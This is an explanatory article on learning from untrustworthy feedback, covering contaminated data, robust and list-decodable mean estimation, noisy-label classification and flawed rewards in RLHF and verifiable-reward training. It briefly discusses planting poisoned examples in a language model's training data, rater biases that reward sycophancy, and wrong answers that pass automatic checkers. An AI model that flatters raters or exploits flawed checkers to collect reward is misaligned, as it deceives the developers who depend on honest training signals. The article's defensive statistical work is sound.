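# Which Assumptions Make It Possible to Learn from Untrustworthy Feedback

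## What untrustworthy feedback is and why some assumption is always needed

In statistics and machine learning, feedback is the information a learner gets about what it is trying to find out or do well, such as measurements, labels on photographs, star ratings, or rewards. Most methods assume that feedback is right on average. Untrustworthy feedback can be wrong in ways the learner cannot detect from the feedback alone. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least 1960, when John Tukey worked on samples containing a few contaminated measurements. It now matters to AI companies too, because they train models partly on human ratings and automatic tests, and both can be wrong.

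A restaurant guide collects star ratings from diners, and its editors want to know the average rating that honest diners would give each restaurant. That average is the *target*, and the ratings the guide receives are the *feedback*. Some restaurants pay for reviews, so the editors also need an *error model*, a statement of how the feedback may differ from the target. One example is "one review in five comes from someone the restaurant paid, and those people always give five stars". "Anything could be fake" is also an error model, but a much less useful one.

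Paid reviews are common. Tripadvisor (2025) reported that 2.7 million of the 31.1 million reviews submitted in 2024 were fraudulent. Businesses boosting their own ratings accounted for 54% of the fraud. *Fake It Till You Make It*, an older study of the review site Yelp, found that the site filtered out roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. Both figures depend on what the sites caught. Nobody knows how many paid reviews got through, which is the number the editors would need.

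### Random and systematic error

Honest diners can rate the same restaurant differently, for example because one of them got cold soup. Suppose a restaurant deserves 3.0 stars and honest ratings typically differ from that by about one star. The average of n ratings is then typically off by about 1/√n stars, which is a tenth of a star with 100 ratings and a hundredth with 10,000. This is random error, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of ratings grows.

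Now suppose that a fifth of the reviews are paid five-star reviews and the honest ones still average 3 stars. As more reviews come in, the overall average approaches 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 stars, not 3.0. The extra 0.4 is systematic error, which the JCGM, an international committee on measurement standards, defines as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. *Types of Measurement Error*, a US government guide from the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program for people who study diets, warns that repeat measurements do not reduce systematic error. The JCGM adds that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error, but most of the difficulty is in knowing the error.

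Large samples can make people too confident in untrustworthy feedback. In spring 2021, two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States drew on as many as 250,000 responses a week and had tiny margins of error. By the end of May, one of them, run by Delphi and Facebook, put uptake at 70% (Harvard, 2021), while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put it at 53%. These margins of error measure only random error, so they did not account for the 17-point gap.

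### Two worlds with the same feedback

If the editors knew exactly how paid reviewers behave, they could correct for the effect. Suppose they know nothing about it and must recommend one of two restaurants, A or B. Each has a thousand reviews, half with five stars and half with one. A may be excellent, with honest five-star reviews and one-star reviews planted by a rival, while B is dreadful and paid for its five-star reviews. Or the reverse may be true. The editors would see the same two thousand reviews in both cases, so no statistical method could tell them which restaurant is better.

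The general argument needs only a few lines. Take two *indistinguishable worlds*, meaning two situations with different targets that produce exactly the same feedback. (If chance plays a part, every possible set of feedback must be equally probable in both.) Action 1 is right in the first world and action 2 is right in the second. A right action costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. The learner studies the feedback for as long as it likes and then picks action 1 with some probability p. It has nothing else to go on, so p is the same in both worlds. Its expected loss is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be below one half:

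max(1 − p, p) ≥ 1/2.

This bound doesn't depend on the amount of data, so it holds even with infinitely many reviews. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1/2, so in the worst case, no method of using the feedback does better than ignoring it.

One of the worlds may well be far more likely than the other, and then the learner should act on that. But the feedback is equally likely in both worlds, so by Bayes's rule it doesn't change the odds between them. The learner's belief that one world is more likely is therefore an assumption, perhaps a very good one.

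Asking more people does not get around the problem either. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, consider evaluators who are honest on most topics and biased on a few. Say that on some touchy question four evaluators out of ten favour answer A and six favour B. Perhaps the four are honest and the six are flattering somebody, or perhaps it is the other way round. The ten scores look the same. A majority vote picks B in both cases, so whoever relies on the vote has assumed that the majority is honest. (The paper's written proof holds the biased scores fixed from one world to the other, which would leave a visible difference. Swapping the two camps, as its introduction describes, avoids this.)

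A different kind of information does help. Ghasemi and Crowley let the learner see the truth in occasional audits. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) applies the two-world calculation to machines that learn from recordings of someone else's actions. The recordings can be identical in two environments where different actions are best, so more recordings never show which environment the machine is in, but a single informative trial of an action does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a "no free lunch" theorem of the same type for rewards.

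### What an assumption buys

A target is *identifiable* under a set of assumptions if unlimited feedback would determine it. This means that no two worlds allowed by the assumptions have different targets but produce the same feedback. Whether reviews identify good restaurants therefore depends on which assumptions are made. A *structural assumption* restricts the error model or the target, ruling out some worlds before the learner looks at any data.

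*Trusted data*, a portion of the feedback known to be correct, can serve the same purpose. An editor who eats at A without announcing herself may settle the choice between A and B with one meal. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) make the point for data in general in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. When half the data is fake, the fake half can have the same shape as the real half but sit somewhere else, so nothing in the data shows which half is right. A learner may still be able to produce a short list of answers, one of which is accurate, and a few verified data points can then identify it. The number of verified points needed grows only like log(m) for a list of m candidates. This approach still assumes that the verified points are correct, so the editor's dinner helps only if the kitchen did not recognise her.

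Any kind of untrustworthy feedback therefore raises three questions: what the learner cannot find out however much feedback it gets, which assumption changes that, and how wrong the learner will be if the assumption is false. The restaurant with the 3.4-star average illustrates all three. With no limit on fraud, the editors cannot tell whether all its reviews are honest or a fifth were bought and the rest average 3.0. If they assume that a fifth are paid and always give five stars, they can recover the honest average: (3.4 − 0.2 × 5) / 0.8 = 3.0. But if the restaurant never paid anyone, this correction makes an honest business's rating 0.4 stars too low, an error as large as the one it was meant to remove.

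A learner can fail because the feedback does not determine the target, or because the feedback does determine it but no feasible computation finds it. In the first case, a faster computer does not help, and the learner needs another assumption or another source of information. In the second, the learner needs a better algorithm or an assumption that makes the search easier. Charikar and colleagues cite proofs that the second failure occurs in a simple-looking task, finding the flat boundary that separates two kinds of points when some of the data is bad. With few enough bad points, a search through every possible boundary would find a good one, but in many dimensions that search takes far too long. The task is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

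In other cases the learner gets an answer quickly, but only an approximate one. Charikar and colleagues show that when more than half the data is real, a practical algorithm can estimate the average of the real data to within a constant multiple of its spread. That error might be acceptable for a restaurant guide but perhaps not for a drug dose.

### Learning from rewards

The restaurant editors make one choice, while *reinforcement learning* is about learners that make many. An agent acts in some situation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a reward to each situation or action. When feedback is untrustworthy, there are two reward functions, the true one and the one the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues note that the observed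 reward may not even be right on average.

The usual measure of failure is *regret*, how much less true reward the learner gets than the best policy would have. The learner never sees its regret because it observes only the feedback. Theorists normally count learning as successful when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. In the two-world problem, a learner that must choose every round and never gets feedback that distinguishes the worlds fails this test, because its regret after T rounds is at least T/2 in one of them.

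Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put random and systematic error into a single formula. Their learner acts for K rounds, and in each round M sources say whether its behaviour was better than a fixed reference. Each source's probability of saying so may differ from the ideal probability by a total of at most ω over all the rounds. The best achievable regret is about √(K/M) + ω, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, increasing the number of sources from one to a hundred cuts the first term from 100 to 10. If ω is 20, the second term stays at 20 however many sources the learner consults.

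The proof that ω is unavoidable uses the two-world argument again. Every label is a fair coin toss in both worlds, one action is slightly better, and the learner picks the wrong one half the time on average. Shi and colleagues also show that if a standard method treats the labels as having only random error, its regret in bad cases grows like ω√K. With the same numbers, that is 2,000, far more than the error the method ignores.

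### The two ways of training language models

For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the model is the policy. Developers get the rewards in two main ways.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used for tasks where nobody can write down a reward function, such as being helpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, that gives higher scores to the answers raters tend to prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The standard formula for the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model,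 makes the chance that raters prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave these chances unchanged, so the comparisons cannot identify the rewards themselves. This does no harm because the best answer stays the same, and worlds that produce the same feedback are a problem only when they call for different actions.

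The formula allows for raters who sometimes pick the worse answer by chance, but not for habits that raters share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful to raters and that a fluent wrong answer can beat a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines raters who favour answers that agree with the views in the prompt over answers that are true. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews earlier research that found variation in annotators' labels is often more than random noise and has structure. Hiring more raters with the same habits would measure those habits more precisely but would not correct for them.

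*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic checker. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in 2024, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train large reasoning models after their initial training on text. *ReSyn* (2026) describes how the model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs and games among the areas where this works. It says the main advantage is that there is no flawed reward model, and the only failure it names is wrong solutions that pass the check.

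That one failure covers many cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls such rewards hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal", which is a structural assumption. The guide also praises checkers for returning the same score every time. This consistency removes random error, but it also means that a set of unit tests that misses a bug will miss it on every run, so repeating the tests won't reveal it.

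Developers often use both methods on the same model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a large open language model, uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a learned judge that compares answers where no checker exists. It also uses a model to check answers to science and mathematics questions, where a simple answer key might seem enough. Some rewards that are called verifiable are therefore another model's opinion. In tests over 450 training steps, the model checker did 2% better on average than a standard program for matching mathematical answers.

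## Estimating an average when some of the data is adversarial

The editors of the restaurant guide could correct a 3.4-star average because they assumed that paid reviewers always give five stars. Usually nobody knows what the false data looks like. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed an error model that assumes only how much of it there is. Each data point comes from an honest distribution P with probability 1 − e and from some other distribution Q with probability e, so the learner sees draws from

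(1 − e)P + eQ.

The target is the average of P. The number e is the *contamination fraction*. Q can be anything, and an adversary who knows P may choose it to make the estimate as wrong as possible.

There is also a harsher version. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, a survey of the field, let the adversary look at the sample first, delete up to a fraction e of it and put arbitrary points in the gaps. (Malicious label noise is a related model for data with labels.)

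### Mean, median and the breakdown point

Ten diners report how many minutes they waited for a table:

11, 12, 13, 14, 14, 16, 17, 17, 18, 18.

The mean and the median (halfway between the fifth and sixth numbers) are both 15. If an adversary changes the last number to 18,000, the mean jumps to 1,813 but the median stays at 15. Changing the 11 to 18,000 instead would raise the median to 16.5. No matter which single number the adversary changes, or to what, the median stays between 14 and 16.5.

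An adversary who controls four numbers can push the median up to 18, which is still a wait that an honest diner reported. If the adversary controls five, the median is halfway between an honest number and an absurd one, so the adversary can make it as large as they like.

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the mean of n numbers, which approaches zero as n grows, and one half for the median. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that one half is also the breakdown point for a family of estimators in which a data point's pull on the estimate has a fixed limit and never weakens as the point moves farther away.

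No estimator can guarantee a limit on its error once half the data is arbitrary. Suppose five diners report waits near 15 minutes and the other five report the same waits plus 1,000. Either the first five are honest and the adversary invented the long waits, or the reverse. The data is the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the estimate is off by 500 minutes or more. Replacing the 1,000 with a million raises that minimum error to 500,000 minutes. An adversary can't manipulate an estimator that ignores the data and always answers 15, but that estimator has no guarantee either, because the true average could be anything.

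Outside knowledge can limit how far adversarial data shifts the estimated average. If a restaurant is open for five hours, nobody can have waited 1,015 minutes, and a star rating cannot exceed five. These limits on possible values are also structural assumptions, and they hold in many real cases.

### The error that remains below one half

An estimator can be safe from breakdown and still be wrong. To see how wrong, take two possible honest distributions, P₁ and P₂, and measure how different they are by their *total variation distance* t. This is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. Drawn as two curves, each with an area of 1, the distributions overlap in an area of 1 − t. So each is a mixture of a common part C and a part of its own:

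P₁ = (1 − t)C + tA₁

P₂ = (1 − t)C + tA₂.

If the truth is P₁, the adversary adds points from A₂. If the truth is P₂, the adversary adds points from A₁. The learner then sees one of these:

(1 − e)P₁ + eA₂ = (1 − e)(1 − t)C + (1 − e)tA₁ + eA₂

(1 − e)P₂ + eA₁ = (1 − e)(1 − t)C + eA₁ + (1 − e)tA₂.

These are identical when (1 − e)t = e, which means t = e/(1 − e). If the two distributions are closer than that, the adversary doesn't need all of its contamination to make them match, and can add the rest in the same way in both worlds. So an adversary with a contamination fraction of e can make any two distributions within distance e/(1 − e) indistinguishable. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) contains this proof. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses the same fact to derive a general lower bound, in which the unavoidable error is of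 the order of the largest difference in the target between two distributions that close. At e = 1/2 the formula gives t = 1, the largest distance possible, so every pair of distributions is indistinguishable, as in the breakdown result.

Take e = 10%, so that t = 1/9, or about 0.11. Suppose the honest data follows a Gaussian distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. Two such curves with means D apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(D/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Setting this equal to 1/9 gives D ≈ 0.28. An adversary can therefore make two bell curves 0.28 standard deviations apart look exactly alike. The safest estimate is the midpoint, which is off by 0.14 in both worlds, so no method can guarantee an error below about 0.14, even with infinitely many data points. If honest waits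 have a standard deviation of ten minutes, that is 1.4 minutes. (For small e, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives the approximation √(π/2) × e, which is 0.125 here.)

The median reaches this limit. An adversary shifts the median most by putting all the false points at one end. The median m then satisfies 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, which gives m ≈ 0.14. If the adversary can also delete honest points, the limit rises to about 0.25, and the median reaches that too.

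Random error comes on top, but at 10% contamination a few hundred measurements already make it smaller than the part that never goes away.

The bell curve is a strong assumption, and weaker ones leave a larger unavoidable error. Suppose the editors know only that honest waits have a standard deviation of at most ten minutes. Nine tenths of the diners report exactly 10 minutes, and one tenth report a bit over 43. The long waits may be genuine, in which case the standard deviation is ten minutes and the true average is 13.3. Or an adversary may have invented them, and the true average is 10. The editors cannot tell which, so any estimate they choose could be off by at least 1.7 minutes, half the gap between the two averages. In general that gap is σ√(e/(1 − e)), where e is the contaminated fraction and σ is the limit on the standard deviation. The difference from the bell curve is larger when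 contamination is rare. At e = 1%, the unavoidable error is about 0.013 standard deviations for a bell curve and at least 0.05 when only the limit on the standard deviation is known.

With no assumption about the honest data, even a little contamination can make the mean impossible to estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution in which only one value repeats, and that value is the mean and makes up a fraction e of the draws. Without contamination, the learner can find the mean by waiting for a number to repeat. An adversary who can delete a fraction e of the sample can remove every copy of that number, which leaves no information about the mean.

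### Why many dimensions are harder

A data point is often a long list of numbers, such as the answers to a questionnaire or the pixels of an image. The goal is then to estimate the average of each number on the list, and the error is the straight-line distance between the list of estimated averages and the list of true averages. Suppose each list has d numbers and the honest data follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

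Taking the median of each coordinate separately can give a large error in high dimensions, because the same 10% of bad points can be extreme in every coordinate at once. Each median is then off by 0.14 standard deviations, and the errors combine to 0.14 × √d, which is 14 standard deviations when d = 10,000. John Tukey proposed a median that takes account of every direction through the cloud of points, not only the coordinate axes, and its error stays of order e whatever d is. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and the straightforward way to get the same accuracy requires checking a number of directions that grows exponentially with d.

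Throwing out points that look strange doesn't work either. In 10,000 dimensions many small deviations add up, so a typical honest point lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. The adversary can put a tenth of the data at the same distance, all in one direction. None of these points is unusually far out, but together they move the average by 10. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, every fast method known before 2016 worked in high dimensions only if a negligible fraction of the points were bad. Two teams found better methods that year.

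### Filtering

Filtering, one of the methods that came out of this work, doesn't require the learner to find every bad point. Bad points scattered in random directions mostly cancel out. To move the average, they have to lie in a common direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Suppose a fraction e of the points moves the average by δ. Then those points lie, on average, at least δ/e from the true average in that direction and contribute at least e × (δ/e)² = δ²/e to the variance. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the variance is about 900 in the adversary's direction and about 1 in all the others.

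The algorithm, in the randomised version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, goes as follows.

1. Compute the average of the points and find the direction in which they vary most. (This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which a computer finds quickly.)
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would have, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the average along that direction. Give the furthest fraction e of the points a score equal to their squared distance, and all others a score of zero. Delete each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.
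4. Go back to step 1 with the points that are left.

Step 3 also deletes some honest points. But when the variance is too high, the bad points account for at least half the total score, so on average the filter deletes at least as many bad points as honest ones. Since the bad points make up only a fraction e of the data, the fraction of honest points deleted also stays within a small multiple of e, with probability at least two thirds. Each round deletes at least the highest-scoring point, so the process must end. In tests on real datasets with planted bad points, the filter usually finished in a few rounds.

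The stopping rule in step 2 is safe even if many bad points remain, because the same δ²/e calculation shows that they cannot have moved the average far when no direction has excess variance.

If honest data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the final error is of order σ√e. This error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor under that assumption. But the sample size has to grow with d, to somewhat more than d/e points.

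This method relies on the assumption that the spread of the honest data is limited. Whoever runs the filter must supply the limit, because it determines how much variance is too much in step 2. Suppose the long waits of 43 minutes in the earlier example are genuine, but the editors believe that honest waits have a standard deviation of at most five minutes. A filter that strictly enforces this limit will delete the long waits and report an average of 10 minutes instead of 13.3. The deleted waits belong to a real minority of badly served customers, but nothing in the remaining data will look wrong. Setting the limit too high increases the guaranteed error, which grows in proportion to σ.

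The same method can be used to train models. Each training example produces a gradient, which is a small change to the model's parameters, and the model is updated by the average of these changes. A single corrupted example can ruin that average, so data poisoning, in which someone plants false examples in a training set (a language model's, for instance), is partly a problem of estimating a mean. Diakonikolas and Kane describe methods that filter the gradients, assuming a limit on how much the gradients from honest examples vary. These methods guarantee only that training ends at a point where the true average gradient is small, of order √e. For simple models this means the result is close to the best one, but for neural networks it may not be.

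### When most of the data is bad

Suppose only a fraction α = 20% of the data is honest. An adversary can then make four copies of the honest points and shift each copy to a different place, which leaves the learner with five clusters that are identical except for their location. The learner cannot tell which cluster is real, but it could still report all five averages.

Charikar and colleagues developed this approach, in which only one answer on the list has to be accurate, for averages and many other targets. It is known as *list-decodable learning*. (The name comes from error-correcting codes, where a receiver of a badly garbled message may likewise settle for a short list of possible originals.)

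A short list is enough because each candidate for the honest average must have a fraction α of the data clustered around it in the way honest data would be, and clusters that are far apart barely overlap. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) presents the counting argument for bell curves. If the candidates are far enough apart, each has a region to itself that contains at least α/2 of all the data, so there are at most 2/α candidates. With 20% honest data, there are at most ten.

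The accuracy also follows from a short calculation. Suppose the learner finds a group of points whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction and in which at least a fraction α of the points are honest. If the average of those honest points lies a distance D from the group's average, they alone contribute αD² to the variance. So αD² can be at most σ², and

D ≤ σ/√α.

If a fraction α of the data is honest, σ/√α is about 2.2σ when α is 20% and 10σ when α is 1%. Charikar and colleagues obtained an error of this order, up to logarithmic factors. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) gives the bound, including the logarithm, as a constant times σ√(log(1/α)/α) for a list whose length is of order 1/α. If only the spread of the honest data is known, σ/√α is the best possible order, at least for lists whose length is a fixed power of 1/α.

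When most of the data is bad, ordinary filtering fails because it deletes the points farthest from the centre, and the centre may be in the wrong place. If the points vary too much in some direction, a *multi-filter* either trims the extreme ends or divides the points into two overlapping groups, so that at least one group keeps nearly all the honest points. It then repeats this on each group. The squares of the new groups' sizes may not add up to more than the square of the original group's size, which stops the number of groups from growing too large. The first multi-filter needed the honest data to come from a round bell curve. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) aimed for a fast, practical method that needs only a limit on the honest data's spread. Earlier methods that needed only this limit relied on a much slower type of optimisation.

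### Choosing from the list with trusted data

A list of ten possible averages is of little use to someone who needs a single estimate. If a few data points are known to be trustworthy, that person can use them to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the *semi-verified model*.

To see why about log(m) trusted points are enough for m candidates, suppose one candidate is exactly right and the others are at least 6σ away from it. Compare the right candidate with one wrong candidate by counting how many trusted points are closer to each. A trusted point is closer to the wrong candidate only if it lies more than 3σ from the right one in that direction, which has a probability of at most 10% for any distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least half of k trusted points are closer to the wrong candidate is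 at most exp(−0.32k). There are m − 1 wrong candidates, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most (m − 1) × exp(−0.32k). This bound falls below 1% with 19 trusted points for 5 candidates, 36 for 1,000 candidates and 58 for a million.

If some candidates are closer than 6σ to the right one, the vote may pick one of them, but that mistake is comparatively cheap.

A few trusted points are enough because the adversary doesn't control them. The untrusted data looks the same whichever of the five clusters is real, but where the trusted points fall depends on which one is real. The learner needs only enough of them to choose among the five.

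Nineteen trusted points would be close to useless on their own, because in 10,000 dimensions their average is typically about √(10,000/19) ≈ 23 standard deviations from the true mean. But the untrusted data can be used to narrow the possibilities to a few candidates, one of which is within a few standard deviations of the true mean, and the trusted points can then be used to identify that candidate.

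Charikar and colleagues also show how to turn a method that relies on trusted points into one that works without them. The new method picks k points at random from the untrusted data and treats them as trusted. If a fraction α of the data is honest, all k points are honest with probability α^k, so roughly (1/α)^k attempts will probably include at least one fully honest set. With 20% honest data and k = 3, that is about 125 attempts, each of which adds an answer to the list.

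The trusted points must come from the same distribution as the honest data. If the editors check only Monday waits and Mondays are quiet, the vote will favour the candidate closest to a typical Monday wait. An adversary who knows the editors check only Mondays could plant a cluster of false waits near that value.

### Longer lists and computational limits

An error of a few standard deviations is large. For honest data from a round bell curve, lists whose length is a fixed power of 1/α cannot do much better than an error of order √log(1/α), which grows as the honest share shrinks. Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could be more accurate. They proved that it can be as accurate as one likes: for any error r, there is a list of length

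L = exp(C × log²(1/α)/r²)

that contains an answer within r of the truth, where C is some constant. They also proved that no method can manage with a list much shorter than this. Before their work, nobody knew whether the list would have to grow with the number of dimensions, and it does not.

The number of candidates, L, grows quickly as the allowed error r shrinks. With 25% honest data and C set to 1 for illustration, an error of 0.5 standard deviations requires about 2,200 candidates, and an error of 0.1 requires an 84-digit number of them. But the number of trusted points needed is only of order log(L)/r², or about 19,000 for an error of 0.1. Using trusted data alone in 10,000 dimensions would require about a million points.

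Computing time is the obstacle. For fixed α and r, the running time of Chen and colleagues' algorithm grows as a power of d, but the exponent is of order log L, and a further term is doubly exponential in roughly log L. For an error of 0.1, their bound on the running time is far beyond what any computer could handle, so the result is mainly about what can be learned from the data in principle.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe similar gaps when most of the data is good. If the good data follows a bell curve, filtering gets within a factor of about √log(1/e) of the best possible error. If the adversary can delete points as well as add them, closing this gap takes more than polynomial time for every *statistical query* algorithm. Such algorithms use the data only through approximate averages over it, and they include a large share of the known methods. This result is evidence that the problem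 is hard, but another kind of algorithm might still solve it quickly.

The honest data must meet stricter conditions when the learner is estimating a rule that links inputs to outputs instead of an average. In linear regression, each honest output is a weighted sum of the inputs, perhaps with some noise, and the learner must estimate the weights. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) proved that limiting the spread of the inputs is no longer enough. The honest inputs must also be *anti-concentrated*, meaning that not too many of them lie on any one flat surface through the origin.

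Suppose each person answers d yes/no questions at random, and every honest person's output repeats their answer to the same question. The other half of the people are dishonest and report the opposite of their answer to that question. The output is then a coin toss unrelated to any of the answers, whichever question was used. Every question fits half the data, so a list guaranteed to contain the right one must include all d.

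When the inputs do satisfy the condition, a list of order 1/α is possible, but finding it is slow. For bell-curve inputs and a fixed accuracy, the running time of Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm is d/α raised to a power of order 1/α⁸. For 50% honest data, 1/α⁸ is 256. Raghavendra and Yau (2019), in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, independently found an algorithm with a similar running time. It repeatedly assumes that a particular data point is honest, until the assumptions leave only one answer, and these guesses replace trusted points.

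Much faster algorithms may not exist. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) showed that about d/α³ data points are enough to produce a near-optimal list if computing time is unlimited. But they proved that statistical query algorithms need resources that grow like d to a power that increases as α shrinks.

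## Training a classifier on wrong labels

Suppose the restaurant guide needs a program that flags paid reviews. Its moderators label some old reviews "paid" or "honest", and the program learns from these labels. Such a program is a *classifier*, a rule that assigns each example to one of a few classes. The target is the true class of every review, the feedback is the moderators' labels, and the *noise rate* is the probability that a label is wrong.

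The pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. If moderators make mistakes at random, the classifier can become almost perfect even though 40% of its labels are wrong. If an adversary makes the mistakes, 10% is too many for a classifier that needs to be right 90% of the time.

### Mistakes at a constant rate

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the simplest error model. Each label is wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half, independently of the review and of the other labels. The learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which is right about every review.

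The learner can then choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of the reviews. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. This happens at a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees more often. If η is 40%, a rule that is wrong about 10% of reviews disagrees with 42% of the labels, compared with 40% for the right rule. With enough labels, a learner can detect that difference.

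Noise increases the number of labels needed. Suppose the learner must choose from a million candidate rules, with a 99% chance of picking one that is wrong about at most 10% of reviews. If all the labels are correct, 185 are enough. If up to 40% may be wrong, Angluin and Laird's argument requires about 96,000.

The learner can estimate η, the probability that a label is wrong, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules approaches η as labels accumulate. The only assumption it needs about η is that it is below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information about the right rule, and above one half, the opposite of the right rule tends to match more labels than the right rule does.

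Computing time is a separate problem. Suppose a review is paid exactly when it meets every condition on some unknown list, such as "five stars" and "new account". Angluin and Laird proved that finding the list that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard even for rules this simple. But the learner can test the conditions one at a time by looking at the reviews that fail each one. If the condition is on the true list, these reviews are all honest, and moderators label only a fraction η of them "paid". If it isn't, some of them may really be paid, which makes the fraction higher. Keeping only the conditions with a fraction close to η is fast and accurate. Later researchers adapted many other fast algorithms similarly, and according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), these can reach any accuracy below 100% at any constant noise rate below one half.

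### Mistakes that depend on the true class

Moderators may find it easier to miss a paid review than to accuse an honest one. Let m be the fraction of paid reviews that they label "honest" (misses) and f the fraction of honest reviews that they label "paid" (false alarms). It's also more realistic to drop the assumption that some rule is always right, since two reviews can look the same when only one of them is paid. If a fraction p of the reviews of some kind are paid, moderators label a fraction

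q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

of that kind "paid".

The best classifier flags a kind of review when p is above 50%. A classifier that treats the labels as correct flags it when q is above 50%, which can give a different result. With m = 0.2 and f = 0.3, q = 0.3 + 0.5p, so q is above 50% when p is above 40%. The classifier will therefore flag kinds of reviews with p between 40% and 50%, even though most of those reviews are honest, and more labels won't change this.

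Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct for known rates. Training normally minimises the average *loss*, a number that measures how bad an answer is. Write L(paid) for the loss of the classifier's answer if the review is really paid, and L(honest) for its loss if the review is honest. The corrected loss is

[(1 − f) L(paid) − m L(honest)] / (1 − m − f) when the label is "paid", and

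[(1 − m) L(honest) − f L(paid)] / (1 − m − f) when the label is "honest".

If a right answer costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1, rates of 0.2 and 0.3 give these corrected losses:

| Classifier's answer | Label "paid" | Label "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Honest | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Some entries are negative, but their averages are right. Suppose the classifier answers "paid" for a review that really is paid. Moderators label it "paid" 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, as it should be for a right answer. If the review is honest, the average is 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.7 × 1.6 = 1, as it should be for a wrong answer. Minimising the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore minimises the true loss, apart from random error. The methods of Natarajan and colleagues were over 88% accurate on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted.

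The correction fails when the two rates add up to 1. If m = 0.4 and f = 0.6, moderators label 60% of paid reviews "paid" and also 60% of honest ones. The labels then contain no information about the truth, and the formula divides by zero. Near that point, the correction still works on average but magnifies random error. With m = 0.45 and f = 0.5, the entries in the table would range from −10 to 11. The error bound grows like 1/(1 − m − f), so if the denominator falls from 0.5 to 0.05, keeping the same bound takes about a hundred times as many labels.

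Correcting with the wrong error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the guide corrects for m = 0.2 and f = 0.3, but the real rates are m = 0.3 and f = 0.2. The corrected classifier flags a kind of review only if more than 70% of it is paid. Without correction, the threshold would have been 60%, which is closer to the right one.

### Mistakes that depend on the example

Some reviews are harder to judge than others, so *Massart noise* allows each example its own noise rate, between zero and a ceiling η below one half. Equivalently, an adversary is given a random fraction η of the examples and decides which of those to mislabel.

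If some rule is right about every review, a varying error rate seems no harder to handle than a constant one. Each label is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the right rule still disagrees with the fewest labels on average. A learner with unlimited computing time can find it.

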